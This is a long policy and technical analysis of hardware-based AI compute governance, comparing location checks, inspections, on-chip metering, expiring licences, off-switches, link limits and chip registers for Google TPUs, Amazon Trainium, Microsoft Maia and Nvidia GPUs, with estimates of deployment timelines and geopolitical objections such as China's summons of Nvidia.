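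Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had told him in private that chip tracking was feasible. He said its representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account. Foster had not asked why the company did not adopt the tools voluntarily.

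Foster's account is one politician's memory of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood the engineers. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later is better evidence, because a company would not require its customers to use a system it thought could not work.

The word "infeasible" covers two claims. The first is that the chips cannot report a rough location, which Nvidia's software has largely disproved. The second is that smugglers could easily cheat the system, which neither the H100 demonstration nor a tool for willing customers has tested. The SIA also represents many companies besides Nvidia, and its complaint that the technology is untested is out of date for Blackwell but still fair for most custom accelerators.

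### Security features of TPUs, Trainium and Maia

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have hardware security systems that could provide part of what a location check needs, but the companies built these systems to protect their own clouds.

Google's Titan is a security chip on its server boards. It checks the firmware before a machine starts and gives the machine a cryptographic identity that Google's other systems can verify. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips and others throughout its data centres for security. Google did not comment. If the report is right, the hardest technical part of location verification is already done for the TPU, and the open question is whether anyone outside Google could check the result.

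Outsiders can already check whether some ordinary servers belong to Google. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, describes a public Google registry for machines that use TDX, Intel's technology for sealed virtual machines. Each machine's proof includes an identifier for its Intel hardware, which anyone can look up in the registry. The registry doesn't give the machine's location, and it covers Intel processors, not TPUs.

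Google intends the TPU 8tx for confidential inference, which normally lets customers verify the hardware before they send data. If customers can verify the TPU itself and not only its host, a regulator could use the same proof.

Amazon's Nitro is a set of cards, security chips and software that runs the virtual machines in AWS. It can give a customer a signed statement of what software a virtual machine is running. This is weak evidence of which Trainium chip is responding, because the statement is about the virtual machine and the customer has to trust Amazon, which signs it.

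Caliptra is an open design, developed jointly by Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia, for a small security block built into a larger chip. The block checks firmware, holds a secret identity and signs attestation messages, which covers most of what the second step of a location check needs. Anyone can inspect the design, so a regulator would not have to rely on a company's description of how it works. An outsider could verify the identity of a Maia chip with a Caliptra block if Microsoft published the certificates.

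### What each company would have to build

Any custom accelerator would need five things before an outsider could verify its location as Nvidia can with Blackwell: a secret key in each chip, certificates that outsiders can check, firmware that answers challenges quickly, a network route to independent landmarks, and a record of where each chip is supposed to be. The table lists the main gaps.

| Chip | What the company has | Main gaps |
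|---|---|---|
| TPU in Google's own data centres | Titan, and location tracking according to Reuters | Proof that an outsider can check, and landmarks that Google does not run |
| TPU system sold to a customer | The same chip in somebody else's building | Certificates for each TPU, and a record that survives resale |
| Trainium | Nitro, which signs statements about virtual machines | An identity for the Trainium itself that also works outside AWS |
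| Maia | Caliptra, which Microsoft helped to design | Published certificates, and a reason to serve anyone but Microsoft |

A TPU's host server would have to pass on the challenge and the reply. This is a small problem, because the added delay slightly enlarges the circle in which the chip could be but cannot make the chip look closer than it is.

The secret key could be a bigger obstacle, because a software update cannot add secure circuits to a chip that lacks them. For this reason, Nvidia's generation before the H100 could support only part of confidential computing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how a chip's security processor could run an authenticated distance check at start-up. This would suit companies that already include such a processor, while others would have to wait for their next design.

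Timing matters most for Amazon, whose Trainium sales could begin just as the Chip Security Act's mechanism becomes compulsory. Amazon has probably fixed most of Trainium4's design already. If that chip has no key of its own, Amazon could use the server's security chip instead. This would detect when someone moved a complete server, as in the Super Micro case, but not when they moved only the accelerators to other machines.

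Landmarks also have to be chosen carefully when a cloud company is being inspected. The H100 demonstration could credibly use Google's servers because Google had no stake in where the H100 was. If Google's servers timed Google's TPUs, one company would control the timing, the chips and the network between them.

### Inspections for captive fleets

Location checks add little for chips that stay in their owner's data centres, because the location of those chips is rarely in doubt. The checks also do not detect remote rental. Governments lack a reliable count of the chips at each site, and a list of serial numbers that inspectors can verify would provide one.

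CSET prefers pings partly because inspections become more expensive as chips multiply. Thousands of buyers have spread Nvidia GPUs over many countries, but captive chips are concentrated in a few very large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana site held some 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, around half of the company's total. One visit there could cover more chips than hundreds of visits to small operators.

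Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips on a list were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This probability is almost the same whether the list has 50,000 entries or 700,000. Finding a gap of 0.1% with the same confidence would take a sample of about 3,000, which is less than half a percent of the chips at the Indiana site.

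The sample works only if inspectors choose the chips themselves and the company has no time to prepare. Inspectors should also not rely on labels, given what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. They could instead ask each sampled chip to sign a random number, which would be far harder to fake. Companies would need to give inspectors the certificates to check these signatures, but would not need landmarks around the world or new firmware that responds to outside requests over the internet.

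When a designer sells its chips, the buyer may move or resell them. Pings can continue between inspections and after a resale, which is the same advantage they have for Nvidia's GPUs. A sensible rule would therefore require sampled inspections of fleets that the designer runs and regular pings for chips held by others.

Sampling can show that chips on the list are missing, but it cannot find chips that a company left off it. To detect unlisted chips, a government would have to compare the inventory with figures from another source, such as the number of chips that Broadcom shipped or TSMC made.

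## Design studies of on-chip monitoring and licensing

Location checks and inspections show where a chip is, but not what it computes. Engineers have proposed hardware that would report or limit this computation. Some designs count a chip's operations or make the chip depend on licences that expire. Others restrict its links to other chips, or seal it in an enclosure with a second processor that checks its work. These are still design studies and partial prototypes, and no one has shown that any of them can withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

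On-chip monitoring and licensing features would be easier to introduce in custom accelerators than in GPUs, but harder for outsiders to check. Google could put such a feature into its next TPU without Nvidia's agreement. But outsiders know little about a TPU's counters, firmware or network, and every new design would need its own audit. Even if all chipmakers agreed to add a feature now, it would probably take three to six years to reach 90% of the world's AI computing power.

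### Metering operations

A meter counts how much computing a chip does, so that a regulator can check a developer's claim about the size of a training run. Part of this hardware already exists in Nvidia's H100, which has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and link traffic. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and judged these counters the cheapest starting point, but also the weakest against an adversary. Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware (the low-level code built into a device) can access them.

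*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more trustworthy meter, in which protected circuits would count a chosen quantity, such as clock cycles, multiplications or bytes moved to and from memory. The chip would sign each count with its secret key, as it does in a location check. The regulator would verify the signature and add the count to the developer's total.

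Clock cycles are the simplest quantity to count and among the hardest to falsify, but the work done per cycle differs from chip to chip. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, can fill at most a quarter of an Ironwood array in its attention step, so a cycle count would overstate that step's useful work by a factor of at least four. A regulator would need a conversion factor for each chip, and on some chips for each kind of model. It would have to rely on the chip's designer for the details needed to calculate these factors.

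Adding up the counts of many chips is harder still, because the chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two chips together did only 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) avoid this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by attaching a list to each message, with a separate count for every chip that contributed. The receiver keeps the higher figure for each chip instead of adding the figures. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

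A developer could still evade a limit by stopping a run just below it, saving the model and loading it into a "new" run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the system record a fingerprint of all incoming data and accept the data only after an auditor has vouched for it or a delay has passed. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs, and the nine waits alone would take 27 months.

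### Licences that expire

A chip licence is a signed message that allows the chip to do a set amount of work. After that, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains another licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide the system into the licence, a meter and a "throttling action" that takes effect when the allowance runs out. The licence identifies one chip, so the owner cannot use it on another, and carries a serial number, so the chip can reject old licences.

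On-chip licensing has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain features of a processor they already own. Ansari compares Intel's scheme with a design from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance.

Firmware is the quickest way to add licensing, because many chips already refuse to run firmware that their maker has not signed. But an attacker with physical access can disturb the chip's voltage during the signature check, which may cause an unprotected chip to accept unsigned firmware. A single success could let the attacker run firmware without the licensing code.

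Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to remove this single point of failure by scattering thousands of small security blocks through the chip. Each block controls some simple but essential function, such as an adder or a switch that routes data:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its function does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner to the licensing authority.
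3. The authority signs the number with a private key that it keeps elsewhere.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Stealing a secret from the chip would not help, because the chip stores only the public key. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

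The design stops a chip by withholding permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded building. This makes sense where theft is the concern, but it creates a new risk for a cloud company. After a power cut, every chip at the site would restart with an allowance of zero and need new licences before it could do anything. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency ways to deliver them. These would help with a network failure but not with a restart, since cutting the power erases the allowance.

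Google could not credibly license its own TPUs, so a government would need its own key in the TPU's circuits. It would also need to confirm that no path through the chip bypasses the security blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the layout, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. Auditors would have to repeat this work for the TPU 8t, the 8i, Trainium4, Maia 300 and each later design.

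A licence could slow a chip down instead of switching it off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates an Nvidia A100 running calculations typical of language models, with parts of its memory system restricted. Cutting the capacity of the L2 cache, the chip's shared store of recently used data, to an eighth reduced prefill speed by up to 80% and hardly affected decode. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode speed by 80% and hardly affected prefill. The extra circuitry was negligible, and performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

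An owner can make up for an 80% cut by using five times as many chips, which limits how useful this would be. The method also relies on the GPU's cache, and custom accelerators organise their memory differently. Google's first TPU had no caches, so its designers would have needed to restrict something else, such as the data buffers.

### Limits on links between chips

A limit on the links between chips is meant to prevent large training runs without affecting smaller jobs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips into a pod whose members communicate at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it communicates with and limits how many there can be, and a regulator can change that limit.

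One way to enforce a cap is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and give the decryption keys only to approved partners. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic over the H100's fast links to neighbouring GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power. Dedicated encryption circuits, which the H100 already has for its connection to the host server, might have a lower overhead.

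The size of a TPU pod complicates any rule that limits pods. Google's figure of 42.5 exaflops for an Ironwood pod implies about 9,200 chips, while Nvidia's largest linked racks have 72 GPUs. The table's figures are based on 16-bit arithmetic at a third of peak speed, and on the B200 for the rack.

| Group of linked chips | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
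| Nvidia rack | 72 | 180 | More than 5 years |
| Ironwood pod | About 9,200 | About 21,000 | About 16 days |

A rule that let chips communicate freely within their maker's standard pod would prevent a GPU owner from training a large model on one rack, but would allow a TPU owner to train one past the EU's threshold for systemic risk in just over two weeks. The limit would have to apply to the pod's total computing power.

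A limit on each chip's outside connection would also allow larger pods more total bandwidth. Ansari cites a proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, to keep communication outside the pod below 1 gigabyte a second. If that limit applied to each chip, a 72-GPU rack would need about 28 seconds to send a full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each. An Ironwood pod, with 9,200 outside connections, would need about 0.2 seconds.

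Google designs the TPU, its links and much of the software that manages them, so it could enforce a cap across a whole pod. Data centres that mix equipment from several suppliers have different management tools, which O'Gara and colleagues consider a serious obstacle. However, an inspector trained on Nvidia clusters would need Google to explain how its network works.

Fast links may also matter less in future. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. These models are about a hundredth the size of a trillion-weight model, so this does not yet show that the largest developers could do without fast links. A cheater could also compromise only a few chips and use them to pass averaged results between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

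### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes the most ambitious proposal, called flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip checks whether the chip's activity follows set rules, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips.

In its strongest form, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. It can log the work, repeat a random sample of the calculations to check the results, and sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations" without revealing anything else about the model. It needs little computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, so a processor with 1/192 of the GPU's speed could recheck the work of one unit at a time.

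The rules are software, so governments could change them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a change should require signatures from several parties, perhaps several states, so that no single party could impose a new restriction. They also suggest that a device should stop working unless it regularly installs an approved update, such as every three months.

The enclosure is the harder part to build. One design surrounds the chips with a fine mesh of wires and measures its electrical properties. If somebody drills through the mesh, these properties change and the device erases its secret keys. In settings where the owner might openly break the rules, it could also destroy the AI chip with a burst of voltage or by fusing thousands of tiny connections. The enclosure still has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Small security processors with strong enclosures are already on sale,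 but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into even the best of them, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate.

FlexHEG has one clear advantage for custom accelerators: its guarantee processor checks everything that passes into and out of the AI chip, so it can treat the chip as a black box. Google would not have to reveal how the TPU works. The guarantee processor could be open for anyone to inspect.

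Petrie and Aarne's quickest way to add governance checks is to replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because a company other than the chipmaker can make that card. The card could monitor traffic between Nvidia racks, but not traffic over direct links between chips. Those links connect thousands of chips in a TPU pod, so a large training run's traffic might never pass through the card. To cover such a run, Google would have to build the checks into the TPU or its links.

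Amazon is better placed, at least for the network card. It already puts its own network cards into Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and Petrie and Aarne cite its Nitro system as a model for their design. Replacing such cards with a flexHEG version would still be costly for companies that have built their own encryption and management systems around them.

TPUs are also harder to seal. Owners cannot open a sealed enclosure to replace a broken part, so they would have to include spare chips. Adding spares is fairly simple when every chip connects to central switches, as in Nvidia's racks. In the TPU's grid, chips pass data through their neighbours, so one failure disrupts the routing. If 3% of chips failed each year, a 72-GPU rack would lose about two and an Ironwood pod about 280. Google could seal small groups of chips separately, but would then have to protect every link between the groups.

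### How mature the designs are

Ansari rates each mechanism as deployable now, near-term (needs engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development (plausible but has no working prototype), or speculative.

| Mechanism | What the chip needs | Ansari's rating | Extra difficulty with custom accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Protected counters and a signing key | Needs research and development | Counters are private and count differently on each design |
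| Expiring licences | A meter, a stored public key and a way to slow the chip | Near-term using existing security features; needs research against determined attackers | The owner may also be the company that writes the firmware |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of security blocks in the layout | Needs research and development | Each layout needs its own audit |
| Limits on links | Verified identities and control of each link | Speculative on the chip; near-term in outside infrastructure | TPU pods are far larger than GPU racks |
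| FlexHEG | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | Needs research and development | The TPU's grid is hard to seal, and its traffic bypasses the network card |

These ratings summarise published studies, not tests, and the studies are not fully independent of one another. James Petrie is an author of the off-switch paper, both flexHEG reports and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, so much of the optimism comes from a small group that wants the technology to exist. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security. They are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", which is a weaker claim than saying the full design is feasible.

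Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. A year after they wrote, Ansari found no prototype of an on-chip meter fit for regulation, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about on-chip governance features in general. A flexHEG prototype exists, but it measures a chip's power use from outside the chip.

The proposed Chip Security Act would probably not require any of these designs soon. The House committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. The bill is meant to detect diverted chips, not to measure the work they do.

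How much security a mechanism needs also depends on who might attack it. A US cloud company that secretly dismantled thousands of its own chips would risk prosecution and have to keep many employees quiet. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne think existing security features might be enough for domestic regulation. Ansari similarly suggests adapted counters for cooperative companies at home and sealed guarantee processors for agreements between states. Captive fleets in the United States are the easier case, so a government could begin with signed counts from Google's and Amazon's existing hardware, checked by inspectors, without waiting for flexHEG.

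### How long a feature takes to reach most chips

A firmware feature can reach existing chips quickly if they have the security circuits it needs, but a feature built into the silicon takes longer because designers must first include it and new chips must then outnumber old ones.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the design stage takes one to four years. Using Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old generation of chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

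Both estimates depend on how fast the stock of chips grows. Suppose that every new chip has the feature from a certain date, that the total stock of computing power grows by a factor g each year, and that owners retire a share r of the old chips each year. After t years, the share of computing power without the feature is

((1 − r) / g)^t

Epoch's figures imply that g has recently been about 2.5. The table shows how long the feature would take to reach 90% of computing power.

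| Yearly growth of the stock | If owners retire no chips | If owners retire 15% of old chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (recent rate) | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.2 times | 12.6 years | 6.7 years |

Including one to four years of design work, the total is about three to six and a half years at the recent growth rate, or five to ten years if growth slows to 1.5 times. Replacement makes a large difference only when the stock is growing slowly.

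The design stage could be relatively short for custom accelerators. OpenAI took Jalapeño from first design to tape-out in nine months, and Meta plans a new chip about every six months. Google's suppliers also switch generations quickly, so a feature in a new TPU would soon be in most TPUs being made. This speed applies to circuits engineers already know how to build, but Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical protection to take several years to develop, whoever makes the chip.

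A 90% share can also leave a great deal of computing power uncontrolled. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach 125 million by the end of 2027. If the feature first appeared in new chips then, all 125 million would lack it. Anyone who wanted to avoid the controls would look for those older chips, so an early, modest feature may be more useful than a better one that arrives two years later.

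### Whether inference chips are easier to control

Many of the newest custom accelerators are for inference. Governments worry most about who can create a powerful new model, so if inference chips cannot do that, a government could adopt a simpler policy that covers only the chips that can.

The argument has some basis in engineering. Training needs memory for the intermediate results of every layer, fast links between chips and usually more exact arithmetic than inference, so a chip that lacks any of these trains models poorly. OpenAI and Amazon did not design Jalapeño or Trainium3SR for training.

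But other inference chips, such as Google's TPU 8i and Meta's MTIA 450, could also do some training. Exempting chips marketed for inference would give every maker a reason to use that label.

The policy also fails because much of modern training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times through ordinary inference, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Developers also use models to write text or worked solutions, called synthetic data, for training other models. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes both. The company used reinforcement learning to improve R1's reasoning, then trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced.

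By a rough calculation, much of this work could move to inference chips. When a model generates a set of answers and then trains on all of them, training takes about three times as many operations as generation, because the backward pass takes about twice as many as the forward pass. Generation is therefore only a quarter of the operations, but it leaves most of a chip's multipliers idle, waiting for memory. If generation ran at 5% of peak speed and training at 33%, generation would take about two-thirds of the chip time. A developer who moved it to inference chips would need only a third as many training chips.

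Petrie and Aarne note that their metering scheme may not count failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning, because those attempts never leave the chip that made them. Ansari points out that a developer can also get around a limit on training operations by transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, or by using more computing power when the model answers questions instead of when it learns.

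Inference chips also matter directly, since someone who has obtained a capable model needs them to run thousands of copies. The US rules count a chip's total processing performance (TPP) regardless of its purpose, which now looks like the sounder choice. Specialisation helps control in a narrower way, because a chip that should only be decoding has predictable memory use and traffic, so an unexpected job might stand out.

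### Back doors and China's summons of Nvidia

A mechanism that lets a regulator limit a chip could let somebody else do so. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car you bought. Like CNAS, it cites the Clipper chip as a warning, adding that researchers found basic flaws in the system.

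The objection is strongest against licences. An attacker could unlock every chip by stealing the signing key, or disable them all permanently by destroying every copy of it. Petrie recommends splitting the key among several parties, keeping copies in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips. These measures would reduce the damage from one theft but would not remove the risk. The risk is especially large for captive chips, because Google runs its own services and its cloud customers' work on the same kind of hardware.

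Metering poses less danger, because a chip that only signs a count cannot shut anything down, though the reports could still reveal commercial secrets. Nvidia accepts monitoring software that the customer knows about and controls. Some of the danger already exists, because chips that accept only signed firmware depend on their maker's signing key, and a thief with that key might be able to install harmful code.

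Events in 2025 tested whether foreign buyers would distrust chips on these grounds. In April, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules for China. It allowed them again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had called Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips mature. It also cited calls in Congress for tracking features, which the Chip Security Act had proposed in May.

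Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Beijing had also discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government work.

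The episode shows that a proposed mechanism can be enough to create suspicion, since Congress had passed no law and nobody had publicly shown that the H20 had an off-switch. It is weaker evidence that the suspicion reduced Nvidia's sales, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and would have had reason to discourage the H20 anyway. Sales have stayed low since then, and Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Beijing had been slow to approve purchases of the more powerful H200.

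Concern has spread beyond China. In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 column in India's Business Standard, Sharma treats remote control of chips as a threat to national sovereignty. Sharma also notes that there is no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it disabled customers' chips over an export violation.

Supporters of flexHEG would address the distrust by making the design public and sharing control of it. Experts from any country could examine the guarantee processor and compare randomly chosen chips with the published design, and several states would have to approve any new rule. This might persuade a government that had joined an agreement and held one of the keys. It would do little to reassure a buyer if Washington alone held the key, which is why Ansari considers the obstacle to remote disabling more political than technical.

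For custom accelerators, the objection depends on whether customers rent or own the chips. A bank that rents TPUs already depends on Google, which can suspend its account at any time, so an off-switch in the chip would add little to its exposure. A company that buys a TPU system to run in its own building may do so to avoid that dependence. Licences that a foreign government could withhold would take away some of the independence it had paid for, and Google and Amazon could lose buyers in a market they are only starting to enter.

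## Policy analyses: oversight through factories, clouds and data centres

On-chip meters and licences are years away, but a government can already ask who made a chip, who bought it and where it runs, as easily for a TPU as for a GPU. Custom accelerators are simpler to ask about because few companies own them, but the answers are harder to check because those companies report mostly on themselves. Suppliers' records can do much to verify how many chips exist, but they are little help in finding out what the chips compute.

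### Few owners and one foundry

The argument that custom chips make oversight easier starts with the small number of companies involved. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the wafers for the top ten companies' custom AI chips at close to 99%. Counterpoint also expects Broadcom to have 60% of the design-partner market in 2027, and Google to account for 52% of shipments.

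In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that governments should track chips and their supply chain, which is narrow enough to monitor, instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so no single building has to look suspicious. Scher and Thiergart add that if a few countries hold most of the computing power, fewer governments have to take part in an agreement. Ansari also thinks concentrated chip manufacturing makes hardware-based governance practicable, but warns that the opportunity is shrinking.

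These arguments concern AI chips in general, and not every step favours custom accelerators over GPUs. TSMC also makes Nvidia's GPUs, so its 99% share means that one register could cover both kinds of chip, but it doesn't make custom chips easier to count. Custom chips make oversight harder at the design stage because more companies will design them. Nvidia designs most of the world's data-centre GPUs, whereas Google and Amazon, which accounted for all the custom chips in Counterpoint's 2024 figures, will soon share the custom-chip market with Meta, Microsoft and others.

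Even the co-designers are hard to identify. In January 2026 Counterpoint reported that Broadcom was working on Google's eighth-generation training chip and Taiwan's MediaTek on the inference chip. Toyo Keizai reported that by the summer Broadcom was shipping the inference chip. A regulator who relied on press reports might ask the wrong company for its records.

The main advantage of custom accelerators for oversight is that a few companies own most of them. Google owned almost all TPUs and Amazon almost all Trainium chips at the end of 2025, and US authorities can order either company to hand over its inventory. This advantage shrinks as Google sells TPU systems to others.

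### One company as designer, owner, cloud and developer

Google designs the TPU, owns most of the TPUs in use, rents them to customers and trains its own models on them. Amazon is in a similar position with Trainium. A regulator checking either company would therefore rely mostly on records that the company wrote.

Several analyses support parts of this argument. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues more generally that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

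Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins show in *Compute North vs. Compute South* how little cloud companies disclose. In October 2023 they used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies to list which Nvidia GPUs each of 187 cloud regions offered. They found GPUs in 101 regions. Only nine regions had the H100, then the newest, and eight of those were in the United States. They could not find out how many GPUs any region had. The companies treat those quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts they interviewed, including three from the cloud companies, would or could give a number. The census left out TPUs for practical reasons. It would also have missed any chip that a company used only for its own products, because customer interfaces don't list those.

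When a chip's seller and buyer are separate companies, investigators can compare their records. In the Megaspeed case, a survey found about 50,000 fewer GPUs than the company had reportedly imported. When Google keeps a TPU, there is no outside buyer whose records could contradict its own, but its suppliers' records could. Broadcom invoices Google for the chip, TSMC makes the wafers, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory. If Google reported 2 million TPUs and its suppliers' records implied 2.5 million, anyone with access to both could see the difference.

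The objection is therefore weaker for counting chips than for monitoring their use. No supplier knows whether Google used its TPUs last month to train a new model or to answer search queries. When a customer rents a GPU, the customer and the cloud company each have records of the job, but when Google trains a model on its own TPUs, only Google has records.

### A register of chips at the foundry

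A register would record every AI chip when it leaves the factory and follow it from owner to owner. Scher and Thiergart describe the logic: establish where chips are at one point in time, through monitoring of factories or through declarations and inspections, and then keep watch on them. Ansari describes a proposal for pausing AI development, by Ramiah and colleagues, that also includes chip registries. A working register would need four kinds of report:

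1. The foundry reports how many wafers of each AI chip design it has made, and for whom.
2. The packaging company reports how many finished chips passed their tests, and records each chip's serial number or public key.
3. The designer names the first owner and the data centre.
4. Each later owner reports sales, moves and scrapped chips.

This requires no new technology and works for any design. The existing US rules for foundries yield little information about the number of TPUs.

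The second step matters because the number of working chips per wafer varies. Suppose that a wafer has room for 60 processors and that between half and four-fifths of them work. Then 10,000 wafers would give from 300,000 to 480,000 chips. TSMC knows the true proportion, called the yield, but outsiders have to guess. A packaging company could also commit fraud by reporting good chips as defective. If it did this with 2% of 3 million good chips, it could hide 60,000, so inspectors would need to see the rejects destroyed.

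The register would miss chips made before it began. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, those older chips would still supply 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. The register would also miss chips from Chinese foundries, unless China joined. After the first delivery, its accuracy would depend on owners' reports, so it would also need inspections or location checks.

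### Counts of memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging offer another way to count AI chips, since nearly every leading one needs both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components covers wafers made on TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre processes, wafers for CoWoS packaging, and memory. It assigns the components of TPUs to Google and those of Trainium chips to Amazon.

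Epoch AI derives its component estimates from its chip counts, so the estimates cannot be used to check those counts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that any error in the chip counts carries through to the component estimates, and that figures such as yield come from public specifications and analysts instead of the makers. A government with the memory makers' delivery records could instead estimate chip counts from components.

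The result would be a range, because chips differ in how much memory they carry. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives this as a reason why chip counts alone do not show which components are scarce. The same difference limits any estimate that starts from the components. If Google received 288 million gigabytes of memory, it would have enough for 1 million TPU 8i chips at 288 gigabytes each, or 1.33 million TPU 8t chips at 216 gigabytes each. The 8t fleet would have about two-thirds more total TPP. An official would need to know the mix of chips as well as the amount of memory.

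A memory count would miss some chips altogether. Amazon's Trainium3SR uses only memory on the processor itself, so memory makers have no record of it. OpenAI, Google or anyone else could design an inference chip the same way, leaving a wafer count as the only upstream figure. Stockpiling would also make a memory count less accurate, because a company may buy memory a year before it builds the chips.

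### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and governments could require the same of companies that rent out computing power. In Ansari's account, a cloud company would establish a customer's identity, real owners and purpose. The company's billing records already contain much of the other information a regulator would want: which chips the customer used, for how many hours and with what network connections. Ansari rates the use of billing records as possible now and identity checks as possible in the near term.

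Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The company can do this without looking at the customer's data or code. But the amount of computation in a chip-hour depends on the chip. The table shows how many chip-hours a training run of 10^26 operations would take on each chip, using 16-bit arithmetic at a third of peak speed.

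| Chip | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | About 128 million | About 59,000 |
| H100 | About 84 million | About 39,000 |
| Ironwood | About 36 million | About 17,000 |

If a regulator set a warning at 84 million hours with the H100 in mind, an Ironwood customer could train well past the threshold unnoticed. The rule therefore has to convert hours into operations separately for each type of chip.

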